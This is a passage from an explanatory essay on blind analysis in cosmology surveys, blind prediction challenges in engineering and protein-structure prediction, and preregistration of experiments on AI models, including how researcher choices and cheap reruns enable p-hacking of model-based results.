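DES combines three measurements: the correlations between galaxies' shapes, between their positions, and between shapes and positions. Muir and colleagues could not find a change to the catalogue that kept all three believable together. Multiplying every shape by a secret number only approximately imitates a different σ8, and they also wanted to disguise w.

They therefore altered the summary statistics, the few hundred numbers that describe these relationships at different separations on the sky. For each one, the software calculates:

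blinded value = measured value + prediction(reference + secret shift) − prediction(reference)

The predictions come from the same code the team uses to estimate σ8 and w. Each statistic shifts by the amount the model predicts for the secret change in cosmology, so statistics that agreed before the shift should still agree afterwards. If a fault in one statistic made it disagree with the others, that disagreement remains in the blinded data.

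An invented example shows how this works and where it fails. Suppose a model has one unknown quantity, x, and predicts that two statistics will equal 10x and 5x². The reference value of x is 0.80. The table shows the value of x that an analyst would infer from each statistic.

| True x | Secret shift | Fault | Inferred before blinding | Inferred after blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | None | 0.800 and 0.800 | 0.850 and 0.850 |
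| 0.80 | 0.05 | Second statistic too high by 0.3 | 0.800 and 0.837 | 0.850 and 0.885 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | None | 0.700 and 0.700 | 0.750 and 0.757 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | None | 0.700 and 0.700 | 0.900 and 0.922 |

In the second row, the fault is still visible after blinding. In the last two rows there is no fault, but blinding makes the statistics disagree. This happens because the second statistic depends on the square of x, so the effect of a shift depends on the starting value. The software calculates the effect at the reference value, which is wrong if the true value is different. The false disagreement grows with both the secret shift and the distance between the true value and the reference value.

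The method also depends on the model, and more accurate calculations would not remove that dependence. Two parts of the data can disagree because somebody made a mistake or because the model is wrong. Muir and colleagues point out that astronomers discovered dark energy through such a mismatch, when supernova data did not fit a model without it. A team that treats every disagreement as a mistake could spend months trying to eliminate evidence that the model is wrong.

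The blinding is also easy to undo. Anyone with the code can run it on a list of zeros and read off the secret changes. Muir and colleagues acknowledge that the method still requires trust and self-control.

### Hiding the final parameters

Hiding the final numbers is still useful as a last layer of blinding. A team can plot its results with an offset or without numbers on the axes, and still see how precise they are and whether results from different parts of the data overlap. Muir and colleagues suggest keeping this layer after unblinding the summary statistics, especially when the method is new.

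For its six-year results, the DES team used all three levels and removed them one at a time:

| Level | What the team hid | What had to happen before unblinding |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Shapes, multiplied by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1 | Checks on the shapes, such as finding no link with the telescope's blurring |
| Summary statistics | All three kinds, shifted to a secret cosmology | Checks on each kind, and final decisions about the models |
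| Final parameters | The estimated values | Checks that the model fits and that the parts of the data agree |

### Testing the disguises

Muir and colleagues tested their formula on 100 simulated sets of DES data, each with a different true cosmology and a different secret shift. The shifts changed σ8 by up to 0.12 and w by up to 0.5. They used chi-squared to measure how much blinding worsened the model's fit, and set the limit at an increase of 30, about as much as chi-squared would typically vary by chance. None of the 100 cases exceeded it.

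In a harsher test, they varied the settings that describe the galaxies and the instrument, often far beyond plausible values. Four of the 100 cases then exceeded the limit, all with large secret shifts and true values extremely far from the reference. They concluded that the method was safe for the survey's three-year data. But even in the first test, blinding pushed some galaxy properties to the edge of the range the analysis allowed in two cases. A team would normally take that as a sign of a fault, so one member might have to check whether blinding was the cause.

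The evidence for DESI's method is weaker. Andrade and colleagues blinded one simulated catalogue in 16 ways and checked whether the distance scale changed as intended. For one group of galaxies, the results were between 0% and 1.2% above the expected values, each with an error of about 1.3%. This would be accurate enough to hide an answer. However, the quality of the fits in that group varied widely. Chi-squared per degree of freedom should be close to 1, but it ranged from 0.89 to 2.38, and chance would produce 2.38 only a few times in a million. Andrade and colleagues judged each fit against the average of the 16, which compares the blinded versions only with each other, so some secret shifts might still cause false alarms.

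They also tested the method on real data without revealing the answer, by blinding the already blinded catalogue again with a second shift that they knew and could remove. The distance measurements moved broadly as expected, though not by exactly the predicted amounts. Different ways of fitting the doubly blinded data mostly agreed within their errors.

### What happened at unblinding

The KiDS team unblinded its final results only after finishing the analysis, writing the paper with results for all three catalogues and putting it through internal review. Once the team knew which catalogue was real, it added the discussion and conclusions, and listed later changes to the analysis in an appendix.

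Their S8 was 0.815, higher than in earlier KiDS analyses and only 0.73 standard errors from the value found by Planck, a satellite that mapped the microwave background. Wright and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to better estimates of the galaxies' redshifts, along with new sky coverage and better image processing.

One of their checks looked for a pattern in galaxy shapes that lensing should hardly produce. It led them to an error in the positions of some galaxies, so they removed about 4% of the galaxies. But they warn future survey teams that blinding "acted to hamper the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects". They would have liked to compare the new shapes directly with those in older catalogues, but this could have revealed which version was real.

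At the last stage of the DES team's six-year analysis, the combined data failed a test of how well the model fitted them. The team had decided beforehand that the score must exceed 0.01, and it was 0.006. Two checks on whether different parts of the data agreed also failed. The problem seemed to come from the second of six groups into which the team had divided its foreground galaxies by distance. The model fitted best when the redshifts in this group were quite different from the team's estimates.

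The team reviewed most of its analysis and ran the final stage three times with the answer still hidden. It tried wider error margins for the redshifts, another way of describing the redshifts, and different assumptions about how lensing changes the number of visible galaxies. None of these solved the problem, so the team dropped the whole group. The score rose to 0.059, the other required checks passed, and the team unblinded the results.

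Abbott and colleagues say that a detailed plan prevented any decisions after the fact. It did prevent decisions made after seeing the cosmological answer, but the team dropped the group of galaxies because of how the data had behaved. Blinding makes it much less plausible that the team removed those galaxies to get a better answer, as readers might otherwise reasonably suspect. But blinding does not show that the remaining data are sound, because removing the worst-fitting data usually improves the score. In an alternative version of the analysis, one check still scored only 0.004 after the team had dropped the group.

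After unblinding, the team put the group back to see what difference it made. S8 hardly changed, while σ8 and Ωm each moved by about 0.4 standard errors. After submitting the paper, the team found that its software had used slightly different settings in calculations that should have matched. The mistake moved the estimates by less than 0.02 standard errors, so the team disclosed it in a footnote and kept the published numbers.

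Abbott and colleagues list the following values of S8:

| Result | S8 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| DES, first year | 0.747 | +0.027, −0.025 |
| DES, three years | 0.776 | ±0.017 |
| DES, six years | 0.789 | ±0.012 |
| KiDS, final | 0.815 | +0.016, −0.021 |
| Microwave background | 0.836 | +0.012, −0.013 |

The six-year DES value of S8 is 2.6 standard errors below the value from a combination of three microwave background experiments, which gives a higher S8 than Planck alone. This does not necessarily conflict with the KiDS result. When the DES team used only weak lensing, as KiDS did, it found an S8 of 0.783, which is little more than one combined error from the KiDS value.

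DESI unblinded its results in stages. When Andrade and colleagues described the method, the team had unblinded its distances but not its measurements of how fast clumps grow. The team did not reveal the secret model because both results depended on it. But anyone who had seen the distances before and after unblinding could in principle have estimated the model and, from it, the shift in the growth rate.

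### Knowing the previous release

Members of these teams usually know their survey's previous result, and the new data often include the old. Before the DES team unblinded its six-year results, anyone could have guessed from the previous result that S8 would be near 0.776. It turned out to be only 0.013 higher. Researchers who predict a new AI model's behaviour after testing its predecessor are in a similar position.

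Blinding still helps when the team knows an earlier result. Suppose the last release gave 0.776 and the blinded new data give 0.88. Team members can guess that the secret shift is about 0.10, but subtracting it only returns the old answer. They still don't know whether the new data favour a higher or a lower value, which they would need to know to steer the result.

Older data make it easier to undo the blinding when they contain the same galaxies. An analyst could identify the real KiDS catalogue by comparing its galaxy shapes with those in the older data, and could work out DESI's secret shift by finding a few galaxies whose true redshifts were public. Teams can forbid such comparisons, but the KiDS team found that this loses them a good way of finding faults.

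Blinding also cannot hide what a team already knows about its methods. KiDS switched to a newer, more accurate model of how matter clumps on small scales, but earlier work had shown that this model also gives a slightly higher S8. A team that wanted to agree with the microwave background could have made the same choice without looking at any data. The DES team reduced this problem by using simulations to decide which small-scale measurements to leave out, and by settling its models before it unblinded the summary statistics. Settling the models early stops a team from changing them after seeing the answer, but the team may still have chosen them with a preferred answer in mind.

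The final KiDS result was higher than the team's past values, which is some evidence that the team was not repeating them. But the result also moved towards the microwave background value, which everyone on the team knew.

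## Blind prediction challenges in engineering

Engineers have used blind prediction challenges to find out how well people can predict the behaviour of a structure or machine. The organisers describe the structure or machine to several teams, collect their forecasts, and compare them with a result the teams have not seen. Blind analysis uses similar secrecy to stop people from steering a measurement towards an answer.

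### Lambe's classes of prediction

In *Predictions in soil engineering* (1973), Lambe classified predictions by when the engineer makes them and whether the engineer already knows the outcome.

| Class | When the engineer predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the event | Does not exist yet |
| B | During the event | Unknown to the engineer |
| B1 | During the event | Known |
| C | After the event | Unknown to the engineer |
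| C1 | After the event | Known |

Suppose a road embankment on soft clay will sink for three years. An engineer who forecasts the settlement before construction makes a class A prediction. One who forecasts it after a year makes a class B prediction, or B1 if she has seen the measurements so far. A class C prediction, made after the three years are over, can be as blind as a class A one, but only if somebody keeps the measurements secret. A class A prediction doesn't need this secrecy because there are no measurements yet.

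Engineers often use these labels loosely. The organisers of a challenge at Ballina, Australia, built their embankment in 2013 and held the prediction symposium in 2016. They called the forecasts class A because the predictors had not seen the measurements, although some may have been class B or C under Lambe's scheme, given when they were made. They used "class C" for explanations predictors gave after seeing the results, which Lambe would have called C1.

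Morgenstern, a geotechnical engineer at the University of Alberta, grades forecasts by how close they come to the measured value. He calls a forecast excellent if it is within 5%, good within 15%, fair within 25%, poor within 50% and bad beyond that. He applied these grades to several contests, including MIT's embankment competition, which had 10 predictors, and a contest on an embankment at Muar in Malaysia, which had 31.

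### How a challenge runs

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has run three challenges on how metal breaks. The first, in 2012, went as follows:

1. **Specification.** Sandia published drawings of a steel plate about 3 mm thick, with a notch and three holes, and explained how it would pull the plate apart. It asked teams which path the crack would take, and how much force and stretching would start it.
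2. **Calibration data.** Teams received the results of simpler tests on the same batch of steel, so that they could adjust their models to the material.
3. **Deadline.** They had four months, until 15 September, to submit their forecasts.
4. **Test.** One Sandia laboratory broke ten plates and a second broke three more, without knowing how the first had set up its tests.
5. **Comparison.** Sandia compared all 13 teams' forecasts with the measurements, and the teams discussed what had gone wrong.

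Sandia gave the plate a new shape so that nobody could look up the answer or calculate it with a simple formula. It began the experiments only after issuing the challenge, so the experimenters did not know the answer either. The organisers publish every forecast they receive, so failed forecasts appear alongside successful ones, much as they would in a complete trial registry.

### Thirty experts and one wind turbine

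In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a wind turbine with a rotor 10 metres across into NASA's largest wind tunnel. Its engineers finished testing in May and kept the measurements secret. In September it issued instructions for the blind comparison (NREL, 2000). Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001) describe the outcome in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*. Thirty experts from 18 organisations used 19 computer models to predict how the turbine would behave in 20 cases.

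| Wind speed | Quantity | Lowest forecast (% of measured) | Highest forecast (% of measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | Power | 25% | 175% |
| 7 m/s | Force bending the blade | 85% | 150% |
| 20 m/s | Power | 30% | 250% |
| 25 m/s | Force bending the blade | 75% | 150% |

At 7 m/s, air flows smoothly over the blades, and the experts had expected this case to be easy. At 20 m/s, most of each blade stalls, meaning the air separates from its surface and becomes much harder to model.

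Measurement error could not easily explain the experts' wrong forecasts. NREL's pressure readings taken a week apart were almost identical, and the wind speed usually stayed within 0.1 m/s of the target. Some forecasts looked accurate partly by luck, because a few modellers put the force too high on one part of the blade and too low on another, and the errors cancelled out in the total. A designer who relied on such a model would have strengthened the wrong part of the blade.

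One model was clearly better than the rest when the turbine faced straight into the wind. It simulated the airflow around the blades in three dimensions, needed days of computer time per case and could not handle wind from an angle. Its user admitted that it had worked poorly on some other blade shapes.

### An embankment on soft clay

Near Ballina, highway embankments up to 14 metres high had sunk by as much as 6.4 metres in three years, and engineers had struggled to predict how far and how fast this would happen. According to the Australian Geomechanics Society's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*, researchers at the University of Newcastle built a 3-metre test embankment to find out why prediction was difficult. They gave predictors the results of high-quality soil tests and asked them to comment on their uncertainty.

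The organisers received 28 forecasts. The predicted settlement after three years ranged from 0.45 to 1.40 metres, and most forecasts were too low. The lowest and highest forecasts could not both be within 50% of the true value, so at least one was "bad" on Morgenstern's scale.

Clay settles as the weight above squeezes water out of it. Predictors typically assumed that water could pass through this clay about ten times as easily as it could. That would make the embankment sink too quickly at first in their predictions, and they did overestimate the rate of settlement in the first year and underestimate it afterwards. They also overestimated how far the ground would move sideways by the end of construction, but underestimated the movement after three years.

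### Cracks in metal plates

In Sandia's first challenge, nearly every team predicted the force at the first crack to within the spread of the measurements, but only a few predicted how far the notch would have opened by then. Only one team correctly predicted the opening at the second crack. In the nine plates from the main laboratory that cracked along the more common path, the force at the first crack ranged only from 8,127 to 8,416 newtons, while the opening ranged from 1.98 to 2.78 mm. Near the first crack, the force hardly changes as the notch opens, so a team could be badly wrong about when the crack would start and still get the force right.

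Sandia had defined the start of a crack as the moment a 0.1 mm crack appeared on the surface. But cracks began inside the metal, with a loud noise and a drop in force, and often took many seconds to reach the surface. The organisers later decided that the drop in force would have been a better definition, and reported both. They also found that the choice of measure affected which team looked best. One team consistently got the requested numbers right but failed to predict a long period of steady force later in the test, while another predicted that period correctly but got one of the requested numbers wrong.

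In the second challenge, in 2014, Sandia pulled apart a titanium plate at two speeds, one a thousand times faster than the other. Seven of the 14 teams predicted everything up to the maximum force to within 10% of the measured range, and five of those seven also predicted the crack's path at both speeds. Eight teams in all predicted the sudden crack along the correct path, but seven of them overestimated how far the notch would open before cracking, at one or both speeds.

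### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the models. Many engineers use the standard von Mises rule to predict when a metal will start to deform permanently. Under shear, Sandia's titanium did so at only about 88% of the stress this rule predicts. Force predictions from teams that used the rule differed by about 10% from those of teams that used a better one, and two teams concluded that the von Mises rule would probably have led them to predict the wrong crack path.

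Teams also feed different inputs into their models. NREL gave everyone the same description of its turbine, but the description included results from several wind-tunnel tests of the blade's cross-section. Each modeller had to decide which test to trust and how to adjust its results for a rotating blade. NREL left these choices open because designers face them in ordinary work. The organisers at Ballina were surprised by how subjective the choice of soil properties was, even with good laboratory data, and many practising engineers relied on rules of thumb.

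Engineers call it a user effect when two people get different answers from the same program. In a well-known example from 2006, researchers from the University of Edinburgh furnished a flat in an empty tower block in Dalmarnock, Glasgow, gave seven teams a detailed description of it and then set the flat on fire. The teams submitted ten simulations, eight made with the same program, but the forecasts varied widely, mainly because the teams disagreed about how fast the fire would grow.

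User effects also include plain mistakes. In Sandia's second challenge, one team reported the force at a single point on the plate's edge instead of the sum of the forces at all the points, and noticed only after seeing the measurements. Teams also commonly had trouble representing the pins that held the plate. Six of the seven teams that missed the maximum force had predicted too much resistance from early in the test, and the organisers think the way they represented the pins was often the reason.

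Finally, repeated tests can give different results. In 16 tests of the 2012 plate across three laboratories, the crack took one path 12 times and another four times. The difference seems to have come from machining errors of less than a tenth of a millimetre. In the plates that took the more common path, the metal between the notch and one hole was slightly too narrow relative to that between the notch and another hole. Every team had predicted one of the two paths, so judging them against a single plate would have made some look wrong by chance.

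Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, measured this variation more thoroughly, using 19 copies of a 3D-printed steel part with internal cavities. After 0.25 mm of stretching, the force varied between copies by less than 3% of its average. After 1 mm, when the parts were cracking, it varied by 30%, from 5,470 to 7,459 newtons, so no single forecast of the force could have been right for all the copies, however good the model.

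These challenges cannot show how much of the spread comes from each source, because every team made many choices at once. To separate the sources, organisers could ask several people to use the same program with the same inputs, and then vary one thing at a time. The third Sandia challenge was slightly closer to this, because a University of Utah class submitted seven of the 21 forecasts using three chosen methods. But the students shared some information, so their forecasts were not fully independent.

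### Averages and error bounds

NREL's measurements were often close to the average of the experts' forecasts, so a designer who averaged them would have done much better than one who picked an expert at random. This follows from a simple identity:

(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If the true value is 100 and four teams predict 60, 90, 110 and 140, their average is exactly right because the errors cancel. If they instead predict 110, 120, 140 and 150, the average is 130, which is worse than two of the four forecasts. The squared error of the average is never larger than the teams' mean squared error, but averaging cannot remove an error that the teams share. At Ballina most predictors expected too little settlement, and most of NREL's experts overestimated the force bending the blades even in light winds, so in both cases the average would have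 been wrong in the same direction. The best individual model in the NREL comparison beat the average in the cases it could handle, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

Teams were poor at judging their own uncertainty. In Sandia's second challenge, 14 teams each predicted three quantities at two speeds, for a total of 84 forecasts. Only 17 of the central estimates (20%) fell within the range the laboratories measured. Teams gave upper and lower bounds for 69 forecasts, and in 16 of these the central estimate was outside the measured range but the bounds at least partly overlapped it.

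The organisers overstated how often the bounds failed when they put it at 77%. They counted the bounds as successful only in the 16 forecasts where the central estimate was wrong but the bounds contained the result, so they treated forecasts with a correct central estimate as failures. Teams gave no bounds for 15 of the 84 forecasts, so at least two of the 17 correct central estimates had bounds, and possibly all of them did. The true failure rate was therefore between 52% and 74%, which is still poor.

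Wide bounds are not necessarily useful. One team predicted a force of 20,202 newtons, just below the measured range of 20,230 to 20,650, but gave bounds of 10,058 and 24,983. An engineer who designed to the lower bound would have made the part about twice as strong as necessary. Most teams estimated their bounds by varying one or two uncertain inputs, because a full analysis would have taken too long. The teams also had no common definition of a bound, so nobody could say how often the bounds should have contained the result.

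For the third challenge, Sandia let teams predict the 20th and 80th percentiles of the results. These predictions are easier to score because the organisers can compare them with the spread across 19 real parts. After 1 mm of stretching, for instance, the measured percentiles were 5,985 and 6,956 newtons.

### Forecasts after the answer is known

Predictions usually improve once people have seen the result. *Predicted and measured behaviour of a test embankment on Ballina clay* reports that a team's blind forecast of the settlement was good, but its forecasts of water pressure and sideways movement were not. The team had treated the clay as one uniform layer. After the results came out, it divided the clay into two layers, and all three predictions came closer to the measurements. Lim, Pineda and colleagues, in *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay*,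 also found that their blind forecast did not match the measured settlement or how quickly the water pressure fell.

The two-layer model may well be better, since the soil tests had already given the team a reason to divide the clay. But a model of soft ground has many adjustable settings, so an engineer who knows the outcome can usually find a combination that reproduces it. Only a new blind prediction for a different embankment could show whether the team had improved its method or had just fitted the model to this embankment.

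NREL planned for this by adding a calibrated phase after the blind phase of its comparison. Simms and colleagues expected that modellers could use the measurements to tune their existing models for a limited range of conditions, but thought more widely reliable models would take longer. Sandia changed its second challenge based on what it learned from the first. It gave teams the measured dimensions of each plate, because small machining errors had mattered so much, and included tests of how the metal responded to shearing.

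### What a single structure cannot show

A good forecast of one embankment is weak evidence that the forecaster's method works. If 28 predictors each have a 10% chance of coming close by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^28, or about 95%. The chance that the same predictor, whoever it is, comes close on two separate embankments is about 25%, and on three it is under 3%. Organisers therefore need to follow the same people or methods across several tests to pick out the good ones.

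NREL kept the forecasts anonymous in its published results, which was sensible because experts were doing up to several weeks of unpaid work on forecasts that might embarrass them. But anonymity prevents readers from checking whether an expert who did well in 2000 also did well later.

A single test also provides little evidence about other conditions. Forecasts for Ballina's clay do not show how well the same engineers would predict how sand behaves, and Sandia's organisers warned that their first challenge did not test models of sudden impacts or corrosion. The volunteers who enter may not be typical of engineers.

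### CASP and a common score

Biologists have avoided many of these problems with CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Teams try to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, while experimenters who have worked out the shape, or are about to, keep it private. Each round includes dozens of proteins, so one lucky prediction makes little difference.

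Independent assessors compare the forecasts with the proteins' real shapes. For their best-known score, they lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the correct position. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% would give a score of 75 out of 100.

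CASP has used this score for many years, so its results show how much forecasts have improved. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was roughly 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 round, its median was about 92, close to the accuracy of many experiments. In the 2024 round, the best teams predicted most single proteins well but still struggled with RNA.

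The proteins change from round to round, so a rise of a few points might only mean that the later ones were easier. A jump of nearly 30 points in two years is probably too large to explain that way. Sandia changed the metal, the shape and most of the questions each time, which made every challenge a fresh test but left no common scale for measuring progress. Forecasters of AI benchmark scores have such a scale, at least until models come close to the maximum score.

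## Preregistered experiments on AI models

To test the prediction that a new AI model will deceive users more often than the previous one, a researcher might write 50 situations in which a lie would help the model complete its task, give them to both models and count the lies. She could repeat the test several times within an hour, changing the wording slightly each time, until the new model appeared to lie more often.

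### Choices in a test of a model

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro of MIT lists about 30 researcher degrees of freedom in such experiments. The table applies six of them to the deception test.

| Choice | What the researcher could vary |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which of several versions with similar names to test |
| Prompt | Whether the instructions say "help the customer" or "close the sale" |
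| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words |
| Retries | Whether to ask again after a refusal, count it as honest or leave it out |
| Parsing | Which phrases her software recognises as a false statement |
| Grader | Which other AI model judges the answers, and with what instructions |

Vaccaro worries that experiments on model behaviour are both cheap to rerun and flexible in design. With 12 wordings, six pairs of model versions, three temperatures, three ways of handling refusals and two graders, a researcher could run 1,296 versions of an experiment and defend any of them. Psychologists also have many choices, but they have to recruit and pay people each time. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

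Readers often cannot tell which choices a team made. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%.

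### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, to demonstrate the problem. She showed language models a number (the anchor) before asking them to estimate quantities, and varied six things: the model (nine options), the standing instructions (three), the distance of the anchor (three), how she presented the anchor (three), the question (five) and whether she dropped extreme answers (two). These choices give 2,430 versions of the experiment.

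She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from clearly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing which version to report. The researcher could also make the result look thoroughly checked by picking three models that agreed, since nine models give 84 possible sets of three.

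The range exaggerates how much freedom a researcher has on any one question. Only the rule for extreme answers is purely a choice of analysis. Anchoring may vary in strength between models and between questions, so some of the 2,430 results may disagree because they measure different things. The highest and lowest of so many noisy results would also be far apart even if most were similar. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor, but it does show that "language models anchor" is too vague a hypothesis to register.

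### Vaccaro's template

Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template give the exact model version, the date of access, every sampling setting and the full text of every prompt. The date matters because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Researchers also state how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers. If another model grades the answers, they register its version and instructions too. If they plan to check several prompts or models, they list them all beforehand and report every result.

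Researchers can leave some decisions until after a pilot run if they register the rule for making them. For example, they might commit to using harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right. They must also disclose how many prompts they tried during development, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but the team may have chosen that prompt because it produced the answer they expected.

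Vaccaro cites three psychology papers as early evidence that such reforms work, but they support this less well than she suggests. Over half of the preregistered studies in Schäfer and Schwarz's comparison were replications. Scheel and colleagues studied registered reports, which involve a promise to publish. Vaccaro's template asks for a plan without such a promise, so the closest comparison is the one by van den Akker and colleagues, who found no clear difference.

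### When a run costs a dollar

The economist John Horton and his colleagues use language models to simulate people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them as arguing that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistration. In his original 2023 version of their paper, Horton estimated that all its experiments cost about $50 in total.

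In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised February 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning accept that researchers can try prompts until one gives the desired answer. They propose two remedies other than preregistration: repeating each experiment with many variations of the prompt and publishing the code. In one experiment, GPT-4 played people with different politics and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Horton and colleagues repeated it in ten languages and in 20 new scenarios that GPT-4 wrote, ten of them designed to produce different answers. They report that the findings held up. Having a model write the variations leaves researchers with fewer choices, though they still decide which sets of variations to run and report.

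Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying versions of an experiment until one works. She compares AI experiments to systematic reviews, which many researchers now preregister even though they can also reanalyse them at almost no cost. Published code lets others repeat the final version but does not reveal the versions that failed. Critics could look for those themselves, but she doubts that busy reviewers would.

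Experiments on AI models have the advantage of being cheap and quick to rerun. A sceptic can write her own prompts and test a surprising claim the same day, which nobody could do with an experiment on undergraduates. But this works only while the company still offers the model. Horton's first experiments used versions of GPT-3 that are no longer available.

Low cost also weakens Vaccaro's own remedy, because a researcher can spend a dollar to see the result and then register the experiment. She has to confirm on the template that she has not started collecting data, but nobody can check. Registering a test of a released model is therefore like registering an analysis of public data, because in both cases readers have to take the researcher's word for what she has already seen.

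### Registering for the next model

Researchers cannot try out an experiment on a model that does not exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, build a procedure on this:

1. The researchers develop their method on current models, trying as many versions as they like.
2. They register the final prompts, settings, rules for invalid answers and statistical test. They also define which future models are eligible, for example by company, price or minimum benchmark score, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition.
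3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered analysis on it. If too many of its answers are invalid, they move to the next eligible model.

For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues focused mainly on researchers who use a model as a measuring instrument, for instance to sort thousands of documents. They tested the procedure on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. In about half the pairs, it was the second day.

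Thomas and colleagues then imagined a researcher who wanted to find AI-written reviews, or to show that a diet programme had worked by the second day. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. Some used neutral prompts, while others hinted at the desired answer, included a few worked examples or put ten items in one prompt. A set-up counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether a set-up that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the next model released.

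| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 0% | About 50% |
| Threshold for a successful manipulation | 3% | 53% |
| Successful manipulations, out of all valid runs | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Manipulations that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Share of all valid runs below the threshold | 88% | 76% |

They also followed their own procedure, which they registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven set-ups that had succeeded on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on their registered list of pilot models, but including it did not raise the failure rate. All five set-ups that had succeeded on GPT 5.3, the latest model on the list, also failed on Grok 4.20.

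### How much of this is chance

For the food diaries, a failure rate of 73% is weak evidence of protection, because chance alone would produce nearly the same figure. A model choosing between the two days at random would pick the second day in 52 or fewer of 100 pairs about 69% of the time. An independent rerun would therefore miss the 53% threshold in about 30 of the 44 cases, and the next model missed it in 32. In the prospective test, five of the six food-diary manipulations failed, compared with about four expected by chance.

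The coin toss is only a rough guide because every model judged the same 100 pairs. If models tend to misjudge the same diaries, a false result will recur more often than it would with coin tosses. Models that are mostly accurate will all stay close to 49%, the correct figure for this sample. Reusing the pairs also makes the 44 cases dependent, so Thomas and colleagues' confidence interval for the failure rate (58% to 84%) is probably too narrow.

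The bottom row of the table gives a comparison based on the same diaries. Of all valid runs, including those whose set-up had failed on the previous model, 76% missed the threshold, compared with 73% for set-ups that had just worked. Success on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting success on the next, as one would expect if most of the "manipulations" were lucky runs.

Two of the set-ups used the same prompt and a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick the most probable next word. They differed only in top-p, a setting that excludes improbable words and so should hardly matter at that temperature. None of five successful manipulations worked on the next model with the standard top-p, but five of seven did with the lower one. The two set-ups' results for any given model were never more than four percentage points apart, but they often fell on opposite sides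 of 53%.

The threshold was also much easier to reach than statistical significance. Thomas and colleagues point out that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 runs reached that figure, and neither result recurred on the next model.

The procedure would still have stopped a researcher from publishing most of these lucky results, as a fresh test should. But the food-diary figures do not show that the test needed a new model. New diaries might have worked just as well. The full dataset contained 9,161 pairs, so Thomas and colleagues could have repeated each successful manipulation on the original model with 100 new pairs and compared the failure rate with the new model's. They made a similar comparison only for real effects, which they created by changing the mix of diaries. Tests on the next model detected these effects about as often as tests on the original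 model with a resampled set, so waiting for a new model did not noticeably reduce statistical power.

The peer reviews provide better evidence about manipulation, because the correct figure is zero and every "AI" label is a mistake. A set-up that had worked on one model succeeded on the next 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all runs. The difference is uncertain because there were only 23 cases, but it suggests that some manipulations carry over between models. Later models may also have been better at the task, since none of the last five reached 3% with any set-up.

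The strongest argument for the procedure, regardless of these percentages, is that nobody can tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. A researcher who only waits for a newer model can search again for a prompt once it arrives. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one set-up.

A researcher could still register many plans privately and report only the one that worked. Five independent plans, each with a 27% chance of producing a false result, would give her a 79% chance of at least one. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes every plan public after a delay. They also suggest a public registry for all such analyses.

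The procedure suits claims that should hold whichever model the researcher uses, such as an estimate of how many reviews are AI-written. It can also test a prediction about the next model, but it cannot settle a claim about one particular model. For example, a finding that GPT 5.4 deceives users may still be correct even if Grok 4.20 does not deceive them.

### Preregistration in machine learning venues

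Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI research venues do not require preregistration. In 2023 Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short template for studies that build predictive models.

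Some teams now preregister voluntarily. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics evaluate AI, had a registered plan that included measuring how often papers fail to report a model's settings. The paper states that the team registered the plan before posting the preprint, but that alone would not show that they registered it before seeing the data.

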